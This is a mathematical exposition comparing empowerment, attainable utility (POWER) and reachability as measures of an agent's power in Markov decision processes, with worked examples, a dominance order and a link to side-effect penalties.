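# How empowerment, attainable utility and reachability relate and disagree as measures of power

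## The three measures and what each one computes

A measure of power is a formula that scores how much an agent could bring about from its current situation. A person should score higher on an open road with money in hand than in a locked cell, whatever that person wants. Three families of formulas are in use. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes. Attainable utility is how well the agent could do at a given goal, and averaging it over many goals gives a measure of power. Reachability is the probability that the agent reaches a given state if it tries, usually discounted for the time it takes.

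The three measures were developed for different problems. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one utility function that would serve any animal or robot. They drew partly on the board game Othello, where a player with no better plan should prefer positions with more available moves. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues wanted to prove a result about how ideal agents behave, and started from a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues wanted to keep a machine from doing careless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room, and used reachability to measure that damage.

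### States, policies and value

All three measures can use a Markov decision process, a model that describes a world as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Goals come in through a reward function $R$, which attaches a number to every state. The agent collects the reward of each state it passes through, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks whatever comes later: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face amount. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected discounted total,

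$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right],$$

and the optimal value $V_R^*(s)$ is what the best policy for $R$ would earn. This is the attainable utility of $R$ at $s$.

It often helps to describe an agent's behavior by its occupancy, the share of discounted time it spends in each state, and ignore the order of events. Suppose an agent starts in a hallway, steps into a room and stays there. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its occupancy is 0.1 for the hallway and 0.9 for the room. Value is the occupancy-weighted average of the rewards, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses this fact to rank situations without a goal distribution. In its dominance order, one situation is at least as powerful as another if the agent can do at least as well from it for every possible reward function.

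The simplest world for comparing the measures is a menu, a one-shot choice in which each action gives a probability distribution over final outcomes. As a Markov decision process, a menu is a starting state whose actions lead to outcome states that the agent never leaves.

### Bits and channel capacity

Empowerment borrows its mathematics from the theory of communication. The uncertainty in a random quantity $Y$ is its entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something already certain. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the part of that uncertainty that disappears, on average, for someone who knows $X$:

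$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

A switch with two positions is wired to a lamp with two colours, and each position always produces a different colour. If the person at the switch uses both positions equally often, the mutual information between switch and lamp is 1 bit. If they choose the left position nine times in ten, it drops to 0.47 bits, and if they always choose left it is 0, although the wiring has not changed. Channel capacity is the greatest mutual information that any way of using the switch could produce, so it is 1 bit here whatever the person's habits.

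If the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, knowing the switch position still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, and the capacity falls to $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. At a fault rate of 50% the capacity is 0. At 100% it is back to 1 bit, because a person who knows the lamp is always wrong can still choose its colour.

### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world itself as the wiring. The agent's next $n$ actions are the signal, and its sensor reading $O_n$ after the last of them is what arrives. The $n$-step empowerment of a state is the capacity of that channel:

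$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, O_n \mid s).$$

If every sequence of actions has one certain result, empowerment is $\log_2 k$ bits, where $k$ is the number of different readings the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) prove this in *Empowerment*. $H(O_n \mid A)$ is then zero, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading, which is greatest when the agent chooses its actions so that all $k$ readings are equally likely. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading therefore has 0 bits. On an infinite square grid, an agent that can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell can reach 5 cells within one step and 13 within two, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits for one step and $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits for two.

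The formula for empowerment contains no goal, but someone still has to choose what the sensor reports. Klyubin and colleagues added a pushable box to the grid. When the sensor reports only the agent's position, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits in every cell, the same as without the box. When the sensor also reports the box's position, with the physics unchanged, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because routes that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice with a matrix that selects which components of the future state the agent seeks to control.

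The 2005 definition is also open-loop, meaning the agent fixes all $n$ actions in advance and carries them out without observing anything along the way. This can badly understate the agent's control when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a coin toss puts the agent in one of two rooms. The left button turns a lamp red in one room and green in the other, and the right button does the opposite. If the final reading is the lamp's colour alone, an agent that chose its button beforehand has 0 bits of empowerment, because either button gives red half the time. An agent that sees which room it is in before choosing can produce either colour.

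Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, brought this kind of feedback into the framework. In the notation of Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, the closed-loop version maximizes over agents that respond to what they see, and replaces mutual information by directed information,

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

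Each term measures how much the actions so far help predict the latest observation, beyond what could be predicted from the earlier observations. This excludes the influence of observations on actions. In the two rooms, the measure is 1 bit.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) apply the closed-loop form to the whole trajectory of states and note that it is never smaller than the open-loop form. Part of the difference comes from counting routes rather than from feedback. On the empty grid, two steps allow 25 different paths to 13 different cells, so the trajectory form gives 4.64 bits where the 2005 form gives 3.70. The trajectory form therefore counts a choice between routes to the same place as power and the 2005 form does not, which is a substantive disagreement. Salge and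 colleagues conjectured that feedback itself would make little difference in most scenarios, though the coin-toss room is constructed so that it does.

The horizon $n$ is another free choice, and Turner and colleagues object to it. They describe a world in which empowerment depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, however large $n$ gets. A hub with two spokes shows how this can happen. An agent that starts at the hub must step to the end of one spoke and then straight back. Its empowerment at the hub is 1 bit when $n$ is odd, because it can finish at either of two spoke ends, and 0 when $n$ is even, because it always finishes at the hub.

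*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with a discount. Its channel runs from the agent's choice of policy to the agent's state at a random stopping time, with probability $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step. For the hub, this gives $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ bits, which approaches half a bit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. "Empowerment" therefore refers to a family of formulas, and a claim about one need not hold for the others.

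### Average attainable utility and POWER

The second approach starts from goals. Turner and colleagues put a probability distribution over reward functions, the goal distribution, and average the optimal value over it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V_R^*(s)\right].$$

Attainable utility takes the best the agent can do for each goal, assuming it knows the goal, and then averages over goals. A standard choice of goal distribution gives every state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end it can never leave then gets an average reward of 1/2 per step. If the agent can instead settle in either of two states, the average is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two uniform draws.

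Average attainable utility has two defects as a measure of power, and both are easy to see on a menu of four sure outcomes. The best of four uniform rewards is 0.8 on average. The starting state's own reward adds another 0.5, for which the agent can take no credit, since it is already there. And the total depends enormously on the discount factor: it is $0.5 + 9 \times 0.8 = 7.7$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $0.5 + 99 \times 0.8 = 79.7$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, for the same four options. Turner and colleagues' POWER repairs both:

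$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right].$$

The subtraction removes the present state's reward. The remaining rewards start one step from now, and their weights sum to $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The factor in front divides by this sum, so POWER is an average reward per step over the future the agent can control. The menu of four has a POWER of 0.8 at every discount factor. On the hub with two spokes, POWER tends to 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the agent spends half its time at the better spoke end, where the expected reward is 2/3, and half at the hub, where it is 1/2.

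At a fixed $\gamma$, the rescaling doesn't change how states rank, but subtracting the present reward can. The ranking stays the same if all states have the same expected reward, as they do with independent uniform rewards, because the subtraction then lowers every state by the same amount. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the average attainable utility is the expected present reward plus POWER. It therefore ranks a state with expected reward 1 and POWER 0.2 above a state with expected reward 0 and POWER 0.8, by 1.2 to 0.8, while POWER, which counts only future reward, ranks them the other way.

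Computing POWER requires a discount factor and a distribution over goals, but no sensor or separate horizon. The choice of distribution can dominate the result. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the probability is on the goal of being in the dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. Oberman rejects POWER as a measure of human power partly for this reason.

### Reachability

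For reachability the question is whether the agent can get to a particular state $y$, and how fast. Krakovna and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Reach}(s;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(s;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(s;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to arrive. A policy that never arrives contributes nothing. At $\gamma = 1$ speed stops mattering and the formula becomes the greatest probability of ever getting there.

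Discounting can change which route to a state is best, as well as the state's reachability value. Suppose an agent can reach $y$ by a safe road of three steps or by a one-step shortcut that works with probability 0.85 and otherwise puts the agent in a state it cannot leave. Without discounting, the safe road is better and the reachability of $y$ is 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the safe road scores $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and the shortcut scores $0.85 \times 0.9 = 0.765$, so the shortcut is better and the reachability of $y$ is 0.765.

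Reachability gives one number for each target, so a measure of general power has to combine the numbers for many targets. Summing over all states gives total reachability, and dividing by the number of states gives the average. Reachability therefore requires a list of targets, with weights if some matter more than others. A target can also be a set of states, such as every place with drinking water. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of this kind, introduced by Heitzig and Potham, that takes the discounted probability of entering each target set.

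The formulas so far assume that the agent does the best it can. Empowerment maximizes over ways of choosing actions, and the other two measures maximize over policies. All three therefore measure what an agent could do rather than what it will do, which sometimes gives absurd results. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They offer a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent actually knows for each goal. Heitzig and Potham's measure likewise uses a given model of how a human pursues each goal, and doesn't assume that the human does so optimally.

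### The power of a state and the penalty for a change

Reachability and attainable utility also appear in similar-looking formulas that do not measure power. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty for side effects from an agent's reward. The penalty compares the agent's current state with a baseline, such as its starting state or the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. With relative reachability, the penalty is the average loss in reachability compared with the baseline. The attainable utility penalty is the average absolute difference in optimal value between the two states, so it penalizes gains as much as losses.

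A penalty can be large even when the measures of power stay the same. Suppose an agent can reach any of outcomes 1 to 4 out of eight, and a careless step replaces them with outcomes 5 to 8. The agent still has four options, so empowerment and average reachability are unchanged, as is average attainable utility under independent uniform rewards. But half of the eight outcomes have become unreachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. The attainable utility penalty, averaged over the same uniform rewards, is 8/45, or about 0.18, because the best available outcome is now better or worse for almost every goal. Evidence that a penalty works well in an experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about the measure it is based on.

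### One menu under all three

Let a menu offer $k$ sure outcomes out of $m$ that exist. The reading at the end is the outcome itself, so empowerment is $\log_2 k$ bits. For average attainable utility take independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, on the final outcomes. The best of the $k$ rewards is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $x^k$, and the expected best is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^k)\,dx = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

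POWER is the same number, as the menu of four showed. Undiscounted reachability is 1 for the $k$ outcomes on the menu and 0 for the others, with an average of $k/m$. For $m = 8$:

| Sure outcomes $k$ | Empowerment (bits) | Average attainable utility | Average reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

All three columns rise with $k$, so the measures always rank menus of sure outcomes the same way, but their scales differ. When an agent has only one option, empowerment is 0 because there is no choice to make, while average attainable utility is already 0.5, which is what an average goal gets from an outcome the agent did nothing to select. Oberman also objects to POWER on this ground, arguing that a measure of power should track steering and not luck. Average reachability also depends on the outcomes the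 agent cannot reach. Adding eight unreachable outcomes to the world lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25 for the menu of four and leaves the other two measures unchanged.

The shapes of the curves matter when someone averages scores, as Turner and colleagues do when they compare actions by the expected POWER of the states they lead to. Going from four options to eight adds as much empowerment as going from two to four (one bit), less attainable utility (0.09 against 0.13), and twice as much reachability. Suppose an agent can have either a sure menu of four options or a coin toss between a menu of one and a menu of eight. If the scores are averaged after the toss, the sure menu has higher empowerment (2 bits against 1.5) and attainable utility (0.80 against 0.69), but the toss has higher reachability (0.56 against 0.50).

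## When the measures must agree

An agent that can choose any of outcomes 1 to 8 can do everything that an agent limited to outcomes 1 to 4 can do, so no sensible measure of power should give the first agent a lower score. There is no such guarantee when a coin toss decides whether an agent gets a large menu or a small one, and the three measures disagreed in that case. We can also check whether one agent's options include all of another's in situations that involve many steps and chance, by comparing the sets of occupancies the agents can bring about instead of their menus.

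### The set of achievable occupancies

For a fixed state $s$ and discount factor, each policy produces an occupancy, and the occupancies of all policies form a set, $\mathcal{F}(s)$. This set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members, because an agent can choose between two policies at random at the start, with the right probabilities, and follow the one chosen. If there are finitely many states and actions, the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and each corner is the occupancy of a policy that never randomizes.

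If we ignore the moment an agent spends at the start of a menu, every probability distribution over three final outcomes A, B and C is a point in a triangle, with each corner representing one certain outcome. A menu of all three certain outcomes gives the whole triangle. Removing C leaves only the side from A to B, and a dead end gives a single point. A lever that produces A with probability 0.8, and B and C with probability 0.1 each, is a point inside the triangle near A's corner.

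Attainable utility measures how far the set extends in one direction. Since value is the occupancy-weighted average of the rewards, up to a constant factor,

$$(1-\gamma)\,V_R^*(s) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{F}(s)} \sum_x d(x)\,R(x).$$

The reward function $R$ sets the direction, and the best policy for $R$ gives the point of the set furthest in that direction. Average attainable utility is the average, over the goal distribution, of how far the set extends in each goal's direction. POWER is the same average after removing the first time step from every occupancy. An indicator goal, which gives a reward of 1 in a single state $y$ and 0 elsewhere, points toward $y$'s corner, so the extent in that direction is the largest share of its time that the agent can spend in $y$. If the agent can stay in $y$ once it arrives, that share is exactly the discounted reachability of $y$.

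Empowerment measures the set differently, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This is the average evidence, in bits, that an observation drawn from $p$ provides for $p$ over $q$. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and infinite when some outcome is possible under $p$ but impossible under $q$. We can use it to define the radius of a set of distributions, even though it isn't a true distance, since $D(p\|q)$ and $D(q\|p)$ usually differ. The radius is the largest divergence $D(p\|q)$ from any point $p$ in the set to a centre $q$, with $q$ chosen to make that largest divergence as small as possible.

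Ji and colleagues prove that their discounted, closed-loop version of empowerment equals this radius:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \min_q \max_{p \in \mathcal{F}(s)} D(p \,\|\, q).$$

To show that the radius is at least the capacity, suppose the agent picks among several occupancies at random, and let $\bar p$ be their average. The mutual information between its pick and the later state is the average divergence of the occupancies from $\bar p$. Measured from any other centre $q$, the average divergence is larger by exactly $D(\bar p\|q)$. So whatever the centre, some occupancy's divergence from it is at least the mutual information. This holds however the agent picks, so the radius is at least the capacity. To show that the radius is at most the capacity, let the agent pick in the way that maximizes the mutual information. If some occupancy's divergence from $\bar p$ were greater than the capacity,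 picking it slightly more often would increase the mutual information, which is already at its maximum. So no occupancy's divergence from $\bar p$ exceeds the capacity, and neither does the radius.

The faulty lamp, which shows the wrong colour one time in ten, provides a quick check. Its two switch positions give the distributions $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, and the best centre is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Each position lies $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2 = 0.53$ bits from the centre, and this distance equals the capacity.

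*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents an earlier form of this picture, for single actions under fixed policies. It equates the mutual information carried by a person's actual actions with the divergence from the average future to the furthest one. The two are equal only if the person chooses actions with capacity-achieving probabilities. For someone who sets a reliable two-position switch to the left nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.47 bits, but the rarer colour lies $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits from the average.

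### The dominance order

Oberman counts one situation as at least as powerful as another when its set of occupancies contains the other's. Oberman's occupancies record actions as well as states, but keeping only the states matches the sets that Turner and Ji use. The containment test is equivalent to the definition by reward functions. If the first set contains the second, its maximum is at least as large for every reward function. Conversely, suppose the second set has a point outside the first. Because the first set is convex, a plane separates it from that point, and the direction perpendicular to the plane, on the point's side, is a reward function for which the second situation does better.

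Many pairs remain unranked. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one, each of whom can do something the other cannot.

Oberman describes the order as Blackwell-type, after the statistician David Blackwell's similar comparison of experiments. One experiment is at least as informative as another if it serves every decision-maker at least as well, which holds exactly when adding random noise to the first experiment's results can reproduce the second's. For menus, the randomness is in the choice of action instead of the results. Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, proves that one channel's set of output distributions, including all mixtures, contains another's exactly when randomizing the first channel's input can simulate the second. If the inputs are actions, this means that one menu dominates another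 if choosing randomly among its actions can reproduce the outcome distribution of every action on the other menu. Nasser also gives a version in terms of performance. For any rule for guessing a message from the output, and however likely each message is, a sender who chooses inputs to suit the rule has at least as good a chance of a correct guess with the dominating channel. The guessing rule has the same role as a reward function.

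How two menus compare can depend on whether noise is added to the actions or to the outcomes. Suppose one menu offers outcomes 1 to 4 and another offers outcomes 5 to 8. They are equally good in Blackwell's comparison, because renaming the outcomes turns either menu into the other, but they are incomparable in the dominance order, because someone who wants outcome 2 can get it only from the first. Empowerment is a channel capacity, which processing at either end cannot increase, so it respects both orders.

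Oberman writes that all scalarizations, meaning all ways of turning the sets into single numbers, agree on pairs that the dominance order ranks. As stated this is true by definition, since Oberman requires a scalarization never to decrease when the set grows. What needs proof is that a particular formula qualifies, and three do:

- Average attainable utility: a larger set gives at least as large a maximum for each reward function, and averaging preserves the inequality. The same goes for POWER when the starting state is the same, because the formula then subtracts the same reward on both sides.
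- Discounted empowerment: whatever the centre, the furthest point of the larger set is at least as far away as the furthest point of the smaller one. So the smallest possible radius is at least as large too.
- The largest achievable share of time in a given state: this is the attainable utility of an indicator goal, so the argument for a single reward function covers it. Sums and weighted averages over many states inherit the result.

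The measures count as agreeing here even if one rises while the others stay the same. Suppose an agent has three levers, one favouring each of A, B and C, and each lever gives its favoured outcome with probability 0.8 and the other two with probability 0.1 each. Now add a fourth lever that gives A or B with equal probability and never C. The new set of levers strictly dominates the old one, because an agent that only wants to avoid C can now always succeed, whereas before it could succeed at most 90% of the time. Average attainable utility under independent uniform rewards rises slightly, from 0.675 to 0.677. Empowerment stays at 0.66 bits, because the new lever's outcome distribution has a KL divergence of only 0.58 bits from the uniform distribution, and it would have to exceed 0.66 bits to raise empowerment. Reachability doesn't change either, since no single outcome has become easier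 to get.

Some formulas in the three families don't depend on the discounted set at all, and these can contradict the order outright. Consider two lamps, each with a button that the agent gets one chance to press. The first lamp lights for one step and then stays dark forever. The second has an 11% chance of lighting permanently, and otherwise stays dark. At $\gamma = 0.9$, pressing the first button gives the lit state a share of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ of discounted time, and pressing the second gives it $0.11 \times 0.9 = 0.099$. An agent with the second lamp can therefore match the first by pressing with probability 10/11, and it can do slightly better if it wants light. The second lamp dominates. The measures score the two lamps as follows, with independent uniform rewards for POWER:

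| Measure at $\gamma = 0.9$ | One flash | 11% chance of permanent light |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| Discounted empowerment (bits) | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| One-step empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.061 |
| Two-step empowerment (bits) | 0 | 0.061 |
| Reachability of the lit state | 0.9 | 0.099 |

One-step empowerment and reachability both score the dominated lamp much higher. Reachability counts the first arrival and ignores how long the agent can stay, while one-step empowerment ignores everything after the first step. Oberman lists empowerment among the scalarizations without distinguishing Klyubin and colleagues' version from the discounted one, but only the discounted version is safe to include. Reachability is also safe to include if the agent can stay in every target state, as it can in the final outcomes of a menu.

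The dominance order doesn't require a goal distribution, but it still depends on the discount factor. Below $\gamma = 0.89$ the ranking of the lamps reverses, because an impatient agent gets more from a guaranteed flash than from a small chance of lasting light.

### Comparing different states

Oberman defines the order for any two states, but with $\gamma$ below 1 it never ranks two different states of the same world. For different states $s$ and $s'$, consider the reward function that gives 1 in $s'$ and 0 elsewhere. An agent starting at $s'$ gets a positive return, because the reward comes at once. An agent starting at $s$ needs at least one step to reach $s'$, so it can get at most $\gamma$ times that return. So $s$ is strictly worse for this goal, and by the same argument $s'$ is strictly worse for the goal of being in $s$. For example, an open road does not dominate a locked cell, because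 the cell is the better place to start if the goal is to be in the cell.

The order does rank one state under two environments, which is how Oberman uses it. In Oberman's model, a person follows an adviser's recommendations in some fraction of decisions and acts independently in the rest. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, raising that fraction never increases the value the person can guarantee, whatever the person's utility function. The two menus and the two lamps are also cases of one starting state under two environments.

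POWER leaves out the present moment, which makes some comparisons between states possible. Suppose one corridor has doors to rooms A, B and C, a second has doors to A and B only, and the agent can stay in any room but never returns to a corridor. From the next step onward, every occupancy available from the second corridor is also available from the first, so the first has at least as much POWER for every goal distribution. If the present step were counted, neither corridor's set of occupancies would contain the other's, because each occupancy would include time in its own corridor.

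The present moment also stops mattering as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If an agent at $s$ can reach $s'$ with certainty, it can go there and then do whatever an agent at $s'$ would do, and the time spent travelling becomes negligible. In this limit the road does dominate the cell, provided the traveller can get into the cell. States that can reach each other tie. Turner and colleagues show that before the limit, if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. In the limit, two states can differ only if the agent can eventually reach, and keep returning to, different states from each.

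Turner and colleagues also handle the case where $\gamma$ is below 1, by comparing the sets after relabelling states. They say that $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}(s')$ if swapping some states in pairs turns $\mathcal{F}(s')$ into a subset of $\mathcal{F}(s)$. In their main example, an agent on the left can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. An agent on the right also has one neighbouring state, but it can stay in either of the two. Swapping each left state with its counterpart on the right turns everything the left agent can do into something the right agent can do.

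With relabelling, the guarantee no longer holds for each separate goal, since a reward for being on the left still favours the left. Turner and colleagues instead count the versions of any given goal distribution that result from permuting which state gets which reward. They prove that, if $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}(s')$, then $s$ has strictly more POWER than $s'$ in at least as many versions as the reverse. This is what they mean by an inequality holding for most goal distributions. The proof pairs up the versions. Whenever $s'$ has more POWER, swapping the rewards along with the states gives a different version in which $s$ has more.

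A small example shows how weak "most" can be. One option is a dead end, and the other is a pair of states in which the agent can stay in either one. If one of the three states has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, there are three versions, and the pair has more POWER in two of them. If two states have reward 1 and one has reward 0, the pair has more POWER only when the dead end has reward 0, and the other two versions are ties. The theorem covers both cases, even though the pair has strictly more POWER in only one version of the second. The results are also pairwise. Turner and colleagues point out that most versions may favour $b$ over $a$, and most may favour $c$ over $b$, without most of them ranking all three in that order.

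The count gives every permutation equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely in practice than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. An agent can have several goals at once and refuse to sacrifice one for another, so counting reward functions cannot show whether the second claim is true.

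If rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting the states doesn't change the reward distribution. The result for most permuted versions therefore holds for all of them, and $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$. The result for discounted empowerment doesn't require this assumption, because the radius of a set doesn't depend on how the states are labeled. The same is true of the largest achievable shares of time, summed over all states. So if one state's set contains a copy of another's, all three measures must rank the two states the same way or tie them.

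In Turner's example at $\gamma = 0.9$, POWER is 0.59 on the left and 0.67 on the right, and discounted empowerment is 0.30 bits on the left and 0.76 bits on the right. Total reachability is 1.9 on both sides, because either agent can reach its neighbouring state in one step and the measure doesn't depend on whether it can stay there.

Copies are hard to find when $\gamma$ is below 1 because the timing and probabilities have to match exactly. One extra step in a corridor, or a door that sticks 1% of the time, can be enough to break the match. In the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the sets only have to match in long-run shares of time, so the length of the corridor no longer matters. Turner and colleagues still list irregular randomness as an obstacle.

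### Control along the way

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that $n$-step empowerment gives wrong results in some simple worlds. One of their complaints is that it can jump as $n$ changes, as it does in the hub with two spokes. The problem is worse when we compare the hub with a spoke end, because the end has 0 bits when $n$ is odd and 1 bit when $n$ is even, the reverse of the hub. Which state has more empowerment keeps switching however large $n$ gets, even though an agent can move between the two in one step.

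Their other example concerns states that an agent passes through. In a small version of it, a traveller in one of two countries takes the north or south road and then settles permanently in an eastern or western town. In the first country, the north road leads only to the eastern town and the south road only to the western one. In the second, both roads lead to both towns. In both countries, the traveller can be on either road after one step and in either town after two or more, so $n$-step empowerment is 1 bit for every $n$. But a traveller who wants the north road and the western town can have both only in the second country.

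The second country strictly dominates the first, but $n$-step empowerment is equal in both because it depends only on the state at step $n$. It measures control over the road and control over the town, but not the ability to choose them independently. POWER is higher in the second country. Under independent uniform rewards, it is 2/3 there, since the traveller gets the better road and the better town, and 0.617 in the first country at $\gamma = 0.5$, because the better road sometimes leads to the worse town.

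Ji and colleagues' discounted version avoids the jumping but gives both countries the same empowerment. The agent's state at the random stopping time is the starting point with probability $1-\gamma$, a road with probability $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ and a town with probability $\gamma^2$. In the first country, seeing either the road or the town reveals the whole 1-bit plan, so empowerment is $\gamma$ bits. In the second country, the plan contains 2 bits, but the observed state shows only the road or only the town. It therefore reveals at most 1 bit, and empowerment is again $\gamma$ bits. Geometrically, the second country's set has two extra corners, and they lie on the surface of the same ball.

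Turner and colleagues suggest their own fix, measuring the capacity from the agent's actions to the whole trajectory of states under stationary policies (those that always respond to a state in the same way). This separates the countries, giving 1 bit for the first and 2 bits for the second. It also gives the hub 1 bit for every $n$, if the policies don't randomize. Without the restriction to stationary policies, an agent could choose a different spoke on each visit and gain another bit every time it returned, so its trajectory empowerment would be $n/2$ bits, rounded up, and would grow without limit.

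The two lamps illustrate a drawback of the repair. Trajectory empowerment is 1 bit for the lamp that flashes once and 0.061 bits for the lamp with an 11% chance of permanent light, although at $\gamma = 0.9$ the second lamp is at least as good for every reward function on states. Someone could defend this ranking by allowing goals about whole histories, such as wanting the lamp to flash exactly once. The relevant set would then contain distributions over trajectories instead of occupancies, and enlarging that set never reduces trajectory empowerment. But this defense changes which goals count, and POWER separates the two countries without that change.

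## Reachability as attainable utility for single-state goals

Reachability gave the wrong result for the two lamps because it measures only the first arrival in a state, not how long the agent can stay there. This restriction to first arrivals also determines when reachability is a special case of attainable utility.

### From first arrival to value

Suppose an agent earns 1 when it first enters a state $y$, and nothing before or after. If it arrives after $N$ steps, its discounted return is $\gamma^N$, and if it never arrives, its return is 0. The best policy therefore earns $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N}]$, which is the definition of $\mathrm{Reach}(s;y)$. Krakovna and colleagues compute it with a recursion:

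$$\mathrm{Reach}(y;y) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Reach}(s;y) = \gamma \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid s,a)\,\mathrm{Reach}(z;y) \quad \text{for } s \neq y.$$

This is the usual equation for an optimal value, except that it stops at $y$. Total reachability is therefore the sum of attainable utility over all first-arrival goals, one for each state. Average reachability is average attainable utility when every state is equally likely to be the goal.

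An indicator goal is slightly different, because it pays 1 at every step the agent spends in $y$, including later visits. The agent earns nothing until it first reaches $y$, and from then on the most it can earn is the optimal value at $y$ itself. So

$$V_y^*(s) = \mathrm{Reach}(s;y) \times V_y^*(y).$$

The second factor depends only on what the agent can do once it is in $y$. It is 1 if the agent must leave and can never return, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ if it can stay forever.

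Krakovna and colleagues say that attainable utility with indicator goals generalizes relative reachability if the agent cannot reach the goal state again in the same episode. Under that condition the second factor is 1 and the two quantities are equal. In an appendix they prove a similar identity for the normalized value, $(1-\gamma)V_y^*(s)$. That proof needs the opposite condition, that the agent can stay in $y$, so that it collects the reward at every step after it arrives.

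The difference is large even for a state one step away. At $\gamma = 0.9$:

| After arriving in $y$, the agent | Reachability | Value of the indicator goal | Normalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| can stay | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| must leave, but can be back two steps later | 0.9 | 4.74 | 0.47 |
| must leave and never returns | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

If a world has more than one of these kinds of state, no single scaling factor converts indicator values into reachabilities. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) defines reachability as the optimal value of an indicator reward without stating either condition. That definition is correct only if the reward stops after the first arrival.

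There are several ways to make the attainable utility of a single-state goal equal its reachability. *GCHR* (2025), which trains agents to reach goals, makes every goal state absorbing, so an agent that arrives stays there whatever it does. The normalized value is then the reachability. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead clips the values of indicator goals to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping at every step of the recursion gives the reachability exactly, because the value at $y$ is then 1 and each step back multiplies it by $\gamma$. Clipping only the final values would not give the reachability. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a room five steps away where the agent can stay has an indicator value of 5.9, which would be clipped to 1, but its reachability is 0.59.

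We can also leave the world unchanged and divide by the second factor. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) uses this ratio to define a distance between states, and *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) proves that the distance equals $-\log \mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$ under any fixed policy.

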